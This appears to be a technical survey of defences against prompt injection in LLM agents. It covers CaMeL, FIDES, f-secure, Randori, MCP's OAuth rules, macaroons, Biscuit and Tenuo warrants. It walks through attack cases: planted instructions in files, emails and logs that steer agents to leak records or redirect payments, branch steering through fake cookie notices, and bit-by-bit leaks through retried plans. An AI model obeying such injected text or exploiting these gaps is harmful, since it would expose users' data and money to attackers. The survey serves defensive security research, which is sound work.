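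In some tests on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, an agent requested data for one date range and received data for another. The program had no check for this, so it continued with the wrong data. CaMeL lowered the completion rate on the benchmark by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, since better planners anticipate more of what can happen.

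Better planning doesn't solve the problem when the user wants the data to determine the action, as in the earlier request to deal with whatever the accountant is asking for. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In the tests for *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL's planner got around its restriction by writing a loop with a branch for every tool, so that the file could select the actions. With the policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could select them too, and two attacks succeeded this way. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness across many kinds of defence. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the content.

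### Attacks that only change text

Tags record where a text came from, but they don't show whether it is true. As with the Dual LLM pattern, the sender of an email can still make its summary false. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, an attacker who replaces the bill can redirect the payment. CaMeL's stated scope excludes this attack. A policy could forbid payments based on any file, but that would also stop the agent from paying genuine bills that way.

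The text that reaches the user can also contain an instruction. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF containing an instruction, styled as a system message, to forward the file to an outside address. The agent may copy the instruction into its summary, and the user may then follow it. Tallam and Miller propose a separate check on everything the agent displays, but that check would rely on a model's judgement, as a filter does.

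*The LLMbda Calculus* also identifies gaps in the tracking itself. For example, a plan might set a variable called `rich` to true and change it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips that line and never adds the balance's tags to `rich`. The variable still counts as public even though it now reveals that the balance is high, so the plan can act on it in ways that outsiders can see. In another case, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made the value trusted. An attacker cannot write the plan, so these gaps matter only when the planner happens to produce code that contains one of these patterns, but they make CaMeL's guarantee weaker than its design suggests. Tallam and Miller add that a program can leak a secret number by contacting a website that many times, since the site's owner can count the visits.

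### Six design patterns

In June 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner, Debenedetti and others presented CaMeL's approach as one of six ways to build a safer agent in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They thought general-purpose agents were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while built on current kinds of language model, so they looked for narrower agents that would still be useful. All six patterns follow Willison's rule that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

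| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-Selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. | The agent can't read anything and act on it, or do anything outside the list. |
| Plan-Then-Execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. | The agent can't change course, and an injection can still alter what it sends, such as the body of an email. |
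| LLM Map-Reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. The agent then combines the answers. | Most of each document's detail is lost, and a malicious file can still get itself classed as an invoice. |
| Dual LLM | A planner with tools handles untrusted text only through variable names. | The planner can't adapt to what the text says, and the variables may hold false values. |
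| Code-Then-Execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL. | The program must cover every case in advance, and an injection can still alter the content it handles. |
| Context-Minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply. | The reply can't take account of anything in the prompt that the first step did not carry over. |

The last pattern addresses a different danger, an attack by the user. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slip in an instruction to offer a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, and the system then deletes the request, including the instruction, before the model writes the quote.

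*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* applies its patterns to ten kinds of agent, of which programming agents are among the hardest to secure. In the safest design it considers for them, a quarantined model reads outside documentation and converts it into a strict description of the available functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for example. The programming agent therefore loses all the documentation's explanations and examples. In his post on the paper, Willison doubted that this was strict enough. He suggested that an attacker might name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, after the Unix command that deletes everything in a directory.

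### Extensions in 2026

Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check a plan before it runs. CaMeL may carry out many steps before it reaches one that a policy forbids, and by then it has spent money on the run and may have changed something. CaMeLoT converts the program into a simplified model of every path it could take and searches those paths for violations. If it finds one, it sends the planner an example so that it can write a new plan. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. The other six depend on facts that are known only when the program runs, such as who has access to a file at that time.

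*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to write branches for whatever might appear. An average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models, and it improved some small open models by up to 19 per cent. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) likewise found a larger gain for a small model: adding a GPT-5 planner raised the completion rate by 8.6 points for a small screen-reading model and 2.5 points for a larger one.

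Policies do little to protect such agents. A policy for `send_email` can check the recipient, but a click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. An attacker can exploit this by drawing a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already has a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and opens the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation, but found ways to attack both checks.

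Peters-Gill and colleagues studied agents that each run CaMeL and work together. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent fetches the records from a database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinator's planner never reads the instruction, but its program pastes the summary into a message to a third agent, which handles notifications and treats the message as a request from its user. That agent's planner reads the injected instruction and adds a step that emails the records to the attacker.

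Their extension, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so such data has to travel in the variables, which the receiving planner can't read. The variables keep their tags when they pass to the next agent. In the team version of AgentDojo, with no policies switched on, and without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time on average across five models. Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced this to 0.2 per cent, and multi-CaMeL to zero. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than separate CaMeL agents did. Because multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of CaMeL's interpreter, it still misses the influence of a branch that the program doesn't take.

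## 2025: Mark Miller's objection and information-flow designs

CaMeL's name includes the word "capabilities", and it caught the attention of people who had worked on capability security for decades. In May 2025, Alan Karp (2025) forwarded an item from the security writer Bruce Schneier's newsletter to the cap-talk mailing list, in a thread titled *Capabilities and prompt injection*. The item called CaMeL an important advance and included a description of it as an application of "capability-based access control". In 1999, Schneier's company had reviewed E-speak, a Hewlett-Packard system that used C-lists, and judged it flawed because it relied on hiding names. Karp was pleased by the newsletter item and guessed that Schneier had finally understood capabilities.

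Mark Miller replied about twenty minutes later with what he called a "brief cursory reaction" from a discussion in April. In it, he wrote that the tags described in Willison's summary of CaMeL "don't even sound vaguely like ocaps". He had coined "ocap" because people had already used the word "capability" so loosely that it had become meaningless. His worst example was POSIX capabilities, which divide the Unix superuser's powers into named permissions.

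Miller thought CaMeL sounded like taint tracking, which marks secret or untrusted data and carries the mark along as a program copies the data. He said he was not criticising the paper, and he thought the technique could be very valuable against prompt injection. But he didn't think it could provide the hard guarantees that CaMeL's designers claimed. He argued that a fallible programmer might write anything a malicious one might, even if the chance is tiny. A real guarantee would need something like full information-flow control, which would reject too much correct code unless the programmer, human or model, had been trained to write code that passes.

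Miller is right that "capability" is the wrong word for CaMeL's tags, because a capability gives its holder power and the tags give none. The tag on Bob's document lists the user and Bob as readers, but nobody can open the document by presenting the tag. Capabilities and tags also combine in opposite ways. A program with two capabilities can do whatever either one allows, while a value made from two others can go only where both of their tags allow. Later researchers describe CaMeL much as Miller did. Odersky and colleagues say it tracks taint on data, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists it among information-flow defences.

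### How a branch leaks a secret

Miller's point about guarantees depends on the difference between explicit and implicit flows. In an explicit flow, a program copies secret data into something an outsider can see, such as a letter from the bank into an email. Taint tracking catches this because the tag travels with the copy. In an implicit flow, the secret only decides which line the program runs. Suppose an assistant is answering a stranger who wants to meet:

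```
reply = "I can meet on Friday."
if "overdrawn" in bank_letter:
    reply = "I can meet on Monday."
```

Because `reply` contains no words from the bank's letter, simple taint tracking treats it as public and lets the assistant send it. But a stranger who knows how the program works can tell from the day in the reply whether the user's account is overdrawn.

An interpreter can do better by adding the letter's tag to anything the program changes inside the `if` statement, as CaMeL's strict mode does. If the account is overdrawn, `reply` becomes secret and the interpreter blocks the email. But if it isn't, the third line never runs, `reply` stays public, and the mention of Friday reveals that the account is in credit. *The LLMbda Calculus* found this gap in CaMeL. Fenton and Denning had described it in the 1970s.

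*The LLMbda Calculus* addresses this gap with an interpreter that stops the program when it is about to change a public value inside a branch that depends on a secret. The stranger may still learn something from whether a reply arrives. The paper proves a limit on this leak for every program in its language, and a computer has checked the proof. If a program always finishes, outsiders see the same results, with the same probabilities, whatever the secrets are. If it sometimes doesn't finish, the difference they can see between two runs with different secrets is at most the average of the two runs' probabilities of not finishing.

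One leaked bit matters little unless an attacker can collect many. In CaMeL, an ordinary loop outside the tracked interpreter requests a new plan after a failure. Whether a policy blocked the previous attempt can depend on a secret, and the loop doesn't track this dependence. A program could therefore leak the whole secret one bit at a time by testing something different about it on each attempt.

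The CaMeL paper gave no proof of this kind and called formalising the system a "crucial direction" for later work, so Miller's doubt about hard guarantees was justified. His comparison with a malicious programmer is weaker, because the planner never reads the attacker's text and has no reason to write malicious code. But a planner can write dangerous code without an attacker's influence, as CaMeL's did when a user asked it to follow the instructions in a file. The chance of such a mistake depends heavily on the request, and it was not tiny in that case.

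### The price of a full guarantee

Full information-flow control aims for noninterference, which means that nothing an outsider can see may depend on a secret, even indirectly through which branch a program takes. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a Microsoft paper from the same month as Miller's message, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) rejected this goal as too restrictive for agents. They reasoned that it would essentially bar an agent from writing anything public after any step that might have read something private.

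Suppose a user asks an assistant to check for a letter from the bank and then post the lunch menu in a public channel. The menu has nothing to do with the letter, but the model decides to post it after reading a transcript that contains the letter, so nobody can prove that the letter didn't influence the decision. A strict checker therefore blocks the harmless post, rejecting correct code as Miller predicted.

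### f-secure: a planner that reads only trusted data

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) applied information-flow control to agents six months before CaMeL, in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. They divided an agent into a planner, an executor that runs the planner's steps, and a security monitor that decides which results the planner may read. They called the design f-secure, short for "flow-secure".

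Unlike CaMeL's planner, f-secure's planner writes its plan one step at a time and can use trusted results from earlier steps. In one test, the user asked for emails about company budgets and wanted the manager notified if any budget exceeded $1,000. The search returned messages from two colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and a message from an attacker asking for all the budgets. The monitor showed the planner only the colleagues' messages, and the planner notified the manager.

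When f-secure combines data, the result is only as trusted as its least trusted part. A user might ask the agent to append `medical.txt`, which comes from an outside database, to the user's own file `clinical.txt` and send the result to a doctor. The combined file is untrusted, so the planner can't read it, but the planner can still send it by referring to the step that produced it. An instruction in `medical.txt` to send everything to an attacker never reaches the planner.

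Wu and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of probability. Take two sets of data, Q₁ and Q₂, that contain the same trusted items but may differ in everything untrusted. For any request q and any sequence of steps π:

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

An attacker who rewrites the untrusted data therefore can't make any sequence of steps more or less likely. Wu and colleagues prove this for their design, but Costa and colleagues object that the working system lets implicit flows affect its plans. The design does seem to allow this when a step fails. The planner then writes a new step, so an attacker whose file causes the failure could change the plan without the planner reading any of the file.

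In simulated attacks with GPT-4 Turbo, an ordinary agent did what the attacker wanted 28.7 per cent of the time, or 44.5 per cent when the injections were worded more strongly. No attack succeeded against f-secure, but this was almost certain because Wu and colleagues treated every tool's output as untrusted in that test, so the planner never saw an injection. With the same model, f-secure matched the ordinary agent on two benchmarks of tool use and did slightly better on a third, scoring 95 per cent against 90. f-secure's tags record only whether data is trusted, so they don't stop the agent from sending a private file to the wrong person.

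### FIDES: hiding only what would taint the planner

Microsoft's design, FIDES, tracks secrecy as well as trust. Each value has a tag that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. A combined value is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Information-flow researchers call this way of combining tags a join and write it as tag(z) = tag(x) ⊔ tag(y), where z combines x and y.

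The model's output follows the same rule. Nobody can tell which parts of the transcript influenced an answer, so the answer gets the join of the tags on every part.

FIDES has two basic policies. The first lets the agent take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision and the relevant arguments come from trusted data. The second lets the agent send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy alone wouldn't stop an injection from triggering an email, but it would limit what the email could reveal and to whom.

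Under these policies, a single email from a stranger could make an ordinary agent's whole transcript untrusted, and the harness would then block every later consequential action. FIDES avoids this by hiding text in variables, as the Dual LLM pattern does, but it hides only the parts that would change the transcript's tag. The planner might see the dates of three emails and, in place of each subject line, a variable name such as `#read_emails_0.subject`. It can pass the name to a tool or ask a quarantined model about the contents. Unlike CaMeL's planner, it can also open the variable, but doing so makes the transcript untrusted.

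This lets FIDES handle some tasks that depend on what a stranger wrote. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if any of the latest emails proposes a meeting. The planner asks the quarantined model for a yes or no and reads the answer. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model put the meeting details in another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar without reading it. As with the fixed labels in Willison's design, an attacker can change only the answer, but that is enough to create a false meeting. FIDES records each answer's type in the answer's tag, so a policy can accept a yes or no and refuse free text.

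FIDES provides explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee than noninterference. For any given sequence of tool calls, secrets can't affect what the agent writes to public places, but they can affect which sequence it follows. So FIDES would not stop a leak like the one through the choice of Friday or Monday. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for Android phones, make the same compromise. *The LLMbda Calculus* objects that such relaxations are hard to audit, because a reviewer looking at one run can't tell an intended exception from a real leak.

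Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the agents completed these percentages of tasks:

| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with tags and policies | FIDES, policies off | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

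Average completion across the four suites fell from 84 per cent for the ordinary agent to 50 per cent for FIDES with its policies on. Most of this loss appeared even with the policies off, because GPT-4o often mixed up variables or failed to query them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, that part of the loss shrank from about 24 percentage points to 6. The rest is harder to remove with a better model, because in more than 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks the planner has to look at data before it can choose its next step, and many of the banking tasks require it to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

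With the policies off, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. No attacks succeeded with the policies on, after cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly were removed. The test was easier than real use because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the tags covered every place where an injection could appear. A company tagging its own mailboxes and databases would have to guess where attackers might write.

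### Rules for a whole session

FIDES needs somebody to tag the data and write a policy for each tool. People who connect several MCP servers to a ready-made agent usually have nobody to do this. In June 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave them a rule they could check by reading a list of tools. It told them to avoid the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world, because an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three.

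The reasoning is taint tracking with a single tag for the whole session. Willison assumes that an attacker who gets any text in front of the model controls everything it does next, including its tool calls. A single server can create the danger. GitHub's official MCP server could read both private repositories and public issues, which anyone can write, and it could create pull requests that exposed the private repositories' contents. MCP makes such combinations easy because it encourages people to mix tools from different makers, none of whom can see the full set.

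The rule is easy to apply but very coarse. The mail assistant in the earlier example breaks it because it reads strangers' messages, has access to the bank's letters, and can send email. The rule also covers only data theft, so an agent that follows it, with no private data and no way to send anything out, could still delete files on a stranger's instructions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published at the end of October 2025, covers more kinds of damage. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must find another reliable check.

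Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. The developer can let it read messages only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Permissions may also change during a session. An agent could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems. It may have read an injection by then, but it cannot send anything to the attacker.

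Some of these arrangements need finer tracking than the rule suggests. The internal programming agent in Meta's example can access and change production systems, so it must not read untrusted text. The developer enforces this by filtering every source by author, which requires something like data tags.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) liked the rule's simplicity but found a mistake in it. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe", but an agent with both can do harm without any private data. Meta then reworded the diagram and described the rule as a minimum. The rule's fallback, human approval, also has the weakness that Anthropic measured in Claude Code.

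### Planners that know the rules

Miller suggested one remedy for correct code being rejected, which was to train the author to write code that passes. The planners in CaMeL and FIDES aren't given the policies and encounter them when a call fails. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES that gives its planner the rules through the prompt, without training the model. Tool descriptions state which policy applies, and the planner keeps track of its transcript's tag. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

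Kolluri and colleagues also changed how they measured the cost. Earlier studies compared a protected agent that never asked for help with an unprotected one that did whatever it liked. Real products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before consequential actions, so the paper counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent finished without needing any approval. These are the results with o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval |
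|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| The same agent with tags, asking only when a policy fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

By this measure, information-flow control reduces the user's work. Knowing the rules added 9 percentage points, so Miller's solution helps, but about 40 per cent of tasks still go unfinished or need a person. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES over the whole benchmark (19.2 against 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 per cent against 75.7).

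PRUDENTIA avoids some approvals by asking the user to vouch for data, which is called endorsement. Suppose a trustworthy email contains a to-do list with ten items. If the planner opens it in the usual way, the transcript becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten actions. With endorsement, the user can vouch for the email once and PRUDENTIA can carry out all ten. But if the email also contains a hidden instruction, the user has vouched for that too. The study assumed that people would stop any harmful action when asked, which Anthropic's figures give little reason to expect.

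*The LLMbda Calculus* tests the stricter form of Miller's proposal with Randori, an agent that runs on the paper's proved interpreter. Randori's planner first practises on an artificial copy of the environment, where it can fix errors in its code without affecting anything real. With GPT-5.2 and its checks always on, Randori completed 75 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks. CaMeL completed half as many with its policies on and slightly fewer than Randori with them off. These results show no sign of the vast loss that Miller expected, though the margins of error are wide because the suite has only 16 tasks, each run three times.

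Randori also owes part of this result to endorsement, which lets its planner declare that it will trust certain data before it has read any. Without this option, completion fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent with Qwen3.7-plus and from about 65 to 54 per cent with MiMo-v2.5. The tasks that need endorsement include some in which the user asks the agent to read a file and act on it. No checker can allow those tasks and also keep untrusted data away from the action. TypeGuard, a harness that checks agents' code in the programming language Haskell, had a similar problem. Its score on the Slack tasks dropped from 15 to 8 out of 21 when its policies were on, and its designers concluded that many of the tasks require flows that no secure policy would permit.

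Attacks against Randori succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. The planner had already endorsed the file, so the interpreter allowed the payment.

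## 2025 to 2026: credentials that can be narrowed and passed on

CaMeL, FIDES and Randori check a tool call before it leaves the agent. The tool, which often runs on another company's server, receives only the call and a credential, and it carries out any call the credential covers. The harm a mistaken call can do therefore depends on how much the agent's credential covers, which is usually far more than any one task needs.

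### The sum of an agent's powers

As Semgrep pointed out, an agent has the powers of all its connected MCP servers at every step, so an injected email can trigger a shell command. The protocol has no way for the harness to specify that a request came from the mail server and should therefore have access only to the mail tools.

A malicious server could also use these combined powers through sampling, a feature that let a server ask the client's model to complete a prompt. (The client is the part of the harness that talks to MCP servers.) The specification only recommended that a person review such requests, so a client could approve them automatically. The model's answer might then contain calls to the file and shell servers on the user's own machine, and the client would run them without the remote server ever contacting those servers. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026)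 deprecated sampling in July 2026, but it will keep working for at least a year. They also counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main MCP software kits, so the protocol's rules on authority affect many agents.

### What MCP's authorisation rules check

MCP uses OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the standard that lets users give one application access to their account on another. The client calls a server without a credential, and the server rejects the request and directs the client to an authorisation server. The client then opens a browser, where the user approves the access. The authorisation server issues an access token, which the client attaches to every later request.

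Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the version in force since 28 July, binds each token to one server. The client must name the server when it requests a token, and a server must reject any token meant for another. A malicious calendar server therefore can't use the token it receives to read the user's mail. The companion document, *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), also bans "token passthrough". If the calendar server needs data from a third service, it must obtain a separate token there and may not forward the client's.

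These rules protect servers from one another, but the client still has a valid token for each. If text in an email causes the model to call the payment server, the client attaches the payment server's token and the audience check succeeds. Authorisation is also optional in MCP. A local server, which runs as a program on the user's machine and communicates with the client through standard input and output, should not use MCP's OAuth rules. It instead reads its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings it inherits when it starts. Many file and shell servers run this way, so an agent's most dangerous tools may rely only on ambient authority.

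Within one server, OAuth divides access by scopes, which are text labels such as `files:read`. When a server refuses a request, it can name the scope it needs, and the client should request no more than that. If the server names none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. When a later call needs more, the client requests its old scopes along with the new one, so that it doesn't lose permissions it may need again. The procedure has no step for giving a scope back when a task ends, so an assistant that reads mail all morning and sends one message at noon can read and send for the rest of the day. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a small set of scopes and warns that a broad token is hard to revoke, because revoking it interrupts everything the user was doing with it.

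The MCP documents use the phrase "confused deputy problem" for a flaw in the login process. For example, an MCP server might act as a go-between for a document service and use the same client ID there for everyone. When a user approves it once, the document service leaves a cookie in the user's browser. An attacker then registers a new client with the go-between, gives their own website as the return address, and sends the user a link. The document service finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and the go-between sends the attacker an authorisation code that can be exchanged for a token. The go-between is a real confused deputy, and asking for consent separately for each client fixes the flaw, but it doesn't stop a malicious email from misleading a model that reads it.

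The July release also changed how servers refer to stored state, though its designers probably did not have capability security in mind. It removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that needs to remember something between calls now creates a handle, such as a shopping cart ID, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication and advises them to tie each one to a user. An MCP handle thus names a resource without carrying the right to use it, which is the separation that Hardy warned against. The separation is useful here because the handle appears in the model's transcript, and an injection could make the model repeat it to a stranger. Tying the handle to a user stops other users from using it, but the check still succeeds if an injection makes the user's own agent submit the wrong handle.

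### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways for an intermediary program to give another program limited access to a service. The intermediary can handle every request itself, forwarding some and refusing others, as a caretaker does. It can ask the service to issue a weaker credential. It can also make the weaker credential itself, without contacting anyone. The group, most of whom worked at Google, designed macaroons, tokens named by analogy with web cookies, to make the third option efficient.

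A macaroon relies on an HMAC, a keyed hash function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Anyone who has the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work out the key from the code or, without the key, produce the right code for a different message. In a macaroon, the code from each step becomes the key for the next.

Suppose a report server gives an agent a token to read all reports. At 10:00 the agent needs a sub-agent to read one file within five minutes. K is a secret key that only the report server holds.

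| Who adds it | Text in the token | Signature after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Report server | `id = 7F2A` | s₀ = HMAC(K, `id = 7F2A`) |
| Report server | `folder = /reports` | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, `folder = /reports`) |
| Report server | `operation = read` | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, `operation = read`) |
| Agent's harness | `file = /reports/q1.txt` | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, `file = /reports/q1.txt`) |
| Agent's harness | `time < 10:05` | s₄ = HMAC(s₃, `time < 10:05`) |

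The agent's token consists of the first three lines of text and s₂. The harness computes the last two steps itself, since s₂ is the only key it needs. It then gives the sub-agent all five lines of text and s₄, but not the intermediate signatures.

At 10:03, the sub-agent sends this token with its request for the file. The report server uses the ID to find K, recomputes the chain from s₀ to s₄, and compares the result with the signature in the token. It then checks the request against each limit, which Birgisson and colleagues call a caveat. The folder, operation, file and time all fit, so the server returns the file.

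If an injection in q1.txt takes over the sub-agent, it may try to remove the time limit. Deleting that line would require the signature s₃, which s₄ doesn't reveal. Changing 10:05 to 18:00 makes the server's recomputed signature differ from the one in the token. The sub-agent can validly add the line `time < 18:00`, but the server requires every line to hold, so the earlier deadline still applies. The sub-agent can only make the token more restrictive, for example to pass it to another agent that needs the file for one minute. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) studies these properties formally, and Birgisson and colleagues report complete proofs for three versions of the construction.

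The agent's original token remains valid throughout, so the harness must keep it away from the sub-agent. A macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone with a copy can use it. If the narrowed token is in the context of the sub-agent's model, a prompt injection can make the model send it to an attacker, who could then read q1.txt until 10:05.

A caveat can also require proof from someone else. In the paper's main example, an online forum keeps its users' data at a storage service and wants to give access only to a client whose user has logged in as "bob" at a separate login service. The forum picks a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat. The login service can decrypt one copy, which comes with the condition about bob. The forum encrypts the other with the macaroon's current signature, which the storage service can recompute to decrypt it. Once bob has logged in, the login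 service uses the new key to make a second, short-lived macaroon, and the client presents both macaroons to the storage service. The storage service can verify the second one without ever having dealt with the login service. An agent's harness could use the same method to require a person's approval of a payment.

Revocation is weaker than with a caretaker, because no forwarding object sits between the client and the service. Birgisson and colleagues list four substitutes: credentials that last only seconds, caveats that require recent proof, a list of revoked tokens that the service keeps, and credentials split into parts that the client must collect again. A caveat could, for example, require a new proof from a revocation service for each request.

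Macaroons have existed for twelve years. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them, and describes the library that most people treat as the standard as quirky. Madden shows how an OAuth system can treat its usual token fields, such as scope and expiry, as macaroon caveats. OAuth doesn't specify the format of access tokens, so an MCP server could accept macaroons as access tokens without any change to the protocol.

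### How Biscuit differs

Only the service that creates a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the root key K, and anyone with K can make a macaroon with any powers. This is awkward for a company that wants a gateway in front of its MCP servers to check tokens, because anyone who stole the gateway's keys could create new tokens.

Biscuit, which the hosting company Clever Cloud developed to control access to its own systems, is a token inspired by macaroons but uses public-key signatures. The issuer signs the token's first block with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. To let the holder add limits, the issuer also creates a new key pair, includes the public key in the signed block, and sends the private key with the token. The holder signs the next block with that private key, includes another new public key in the block, and discards the used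 private key. The next recipient can add blocks but can't change earlier ones. Under Biscuit's specification, a holder can also seal a token so that nobody can narrow it further.

The limits themselves are more exact. A macaroon caveat is "basically a byte array", in the words of Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), and each service has to invent its own way to write and test conditions. Biscuit has a small logic language based on Datalog, a language for database queries. The two limits on the sub-agent would look roughly like this:

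```
check if operation("read"), resource("/reports/q1.txt");
check if time($now), $now < 2026-12-05T10:05:00Z;
```

The verifier supplies the facts about the request, and every check must succeed. In *Eclipse Biscuit*, Delafargue (2024) names public keys and the structured language as Biscuit's two improvements on macaroons. Biscuit is still a bearer token, so copying remains a problem. Its documentation excludes revocation from the project's goals. Tokens can expire, and the Haskell library can read out revocation IDs, but the service has to keep its own list of revoked IDs. Developers still maintain the software, and the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Biscuit* records changes up to 23 November 2026.

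### Semgrep's proposal for A2A

In January 2026 Semgrep proposed adding capabilities to A2A, a protocol that lets agents from different makers work together. Under the proposal, an agent requests authority for each task, whereas an MCP client keeps its authority for the whole session. For example, to summarize the first-quarter reports for a user, the agent asks the file server for five minutes of read access to that folder and states its purpose. The server issues a capability that covers only the access that the agent requested, the server offers, and its policy allows. The agent must cite this capability in every tool call, and the server checks the file, the operation and the expiry time. If a report contains an instruction to delete all files, the model may follow it, but the server rejects the call.

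To use a sub-agent, the agent asks the server for a weaker version of its capability, such as one that covers a single file and expires at 12:30. The proposal works with several token formats, including macaroons and Biscuit, which would let the agent narrow the capability without asking the server. Each capability has a revocation ID, and servers must reject revoked capabilities. But Semgrep lists no message for revoking a capability, so each server would need its own method.

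The example works because the agent requests authority before it reads anything untrusted. After reading the injected order, the model could request the right to delete and write a plausible purpose for it. The server's policy or a person would then have to refuse, which brings back policy writing and approval fatigue. During the proposed migration, servers would also accept capabilities but fall back to ambient authority when a call has none, so an injected agent could escape its limits by omitting the capability unless the harness requires it. Semgrep presented the design as a specification for discussion and asked readers for support, but did not report a working system.

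### Tenuo's warrants

Niki Niyikiza, a security engineer who founded the company Tenuo, presented a working design in March 2026. Notes on the talk, in ai-era.pages.dev's *Capability-Based Authorization for AI Agents*, describe a signed token called a warrant. It names a tool, an action and limits on the arguments, and it expires soon after the task. Each warrant contains the chain of agents that passed it on, and no link in the chain may be wider than the one before it:

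W₂ ⊆ W₁ ⊆ W₀

Unlike a macaroon or a Biscuit, a warrant is useless to someone who copies it. It names its holder's public key, and the holder must sign each request with the matching private key. The verifier checks that signature, the chain of signatures back to the original issuer, and the arguments of the call. It can run these checks in the harness, in a gateway or in the MCP server, without contacting a central service. A warrant can therefore appear in a model's transcript without letting its readers use it, provided that the private key stays out of the transcript.

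In Niyikiza's demonstration, one agent passed a security investigation to another, with a warrant to read the logs of a login service. When the second agent followed an injected instruction in the logs and tried to fetch a password from a vault, the verifier blocked the call because the warrant didn't cover the vault. The verifier also blocked an attempt to post data to an attacker's website and rejected a copy of the warrant from an agent without the right key. The orchestrating agent usually decides how much authority to pass on, so if an injection has already fooled it, it can pass on all the authority it has but can't grant any it lacks.

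Tenuo reports that warrants cut the success rate of attacks on a group of agents from 90 per cent to zero, without reducing the number of tasks completed. The company ran this test on its own harness, and Niyikiza acknowledged that no public benchmark existed for this kind of delegation. Tenuo also reports that a full check takes about 55 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a call to a language model.

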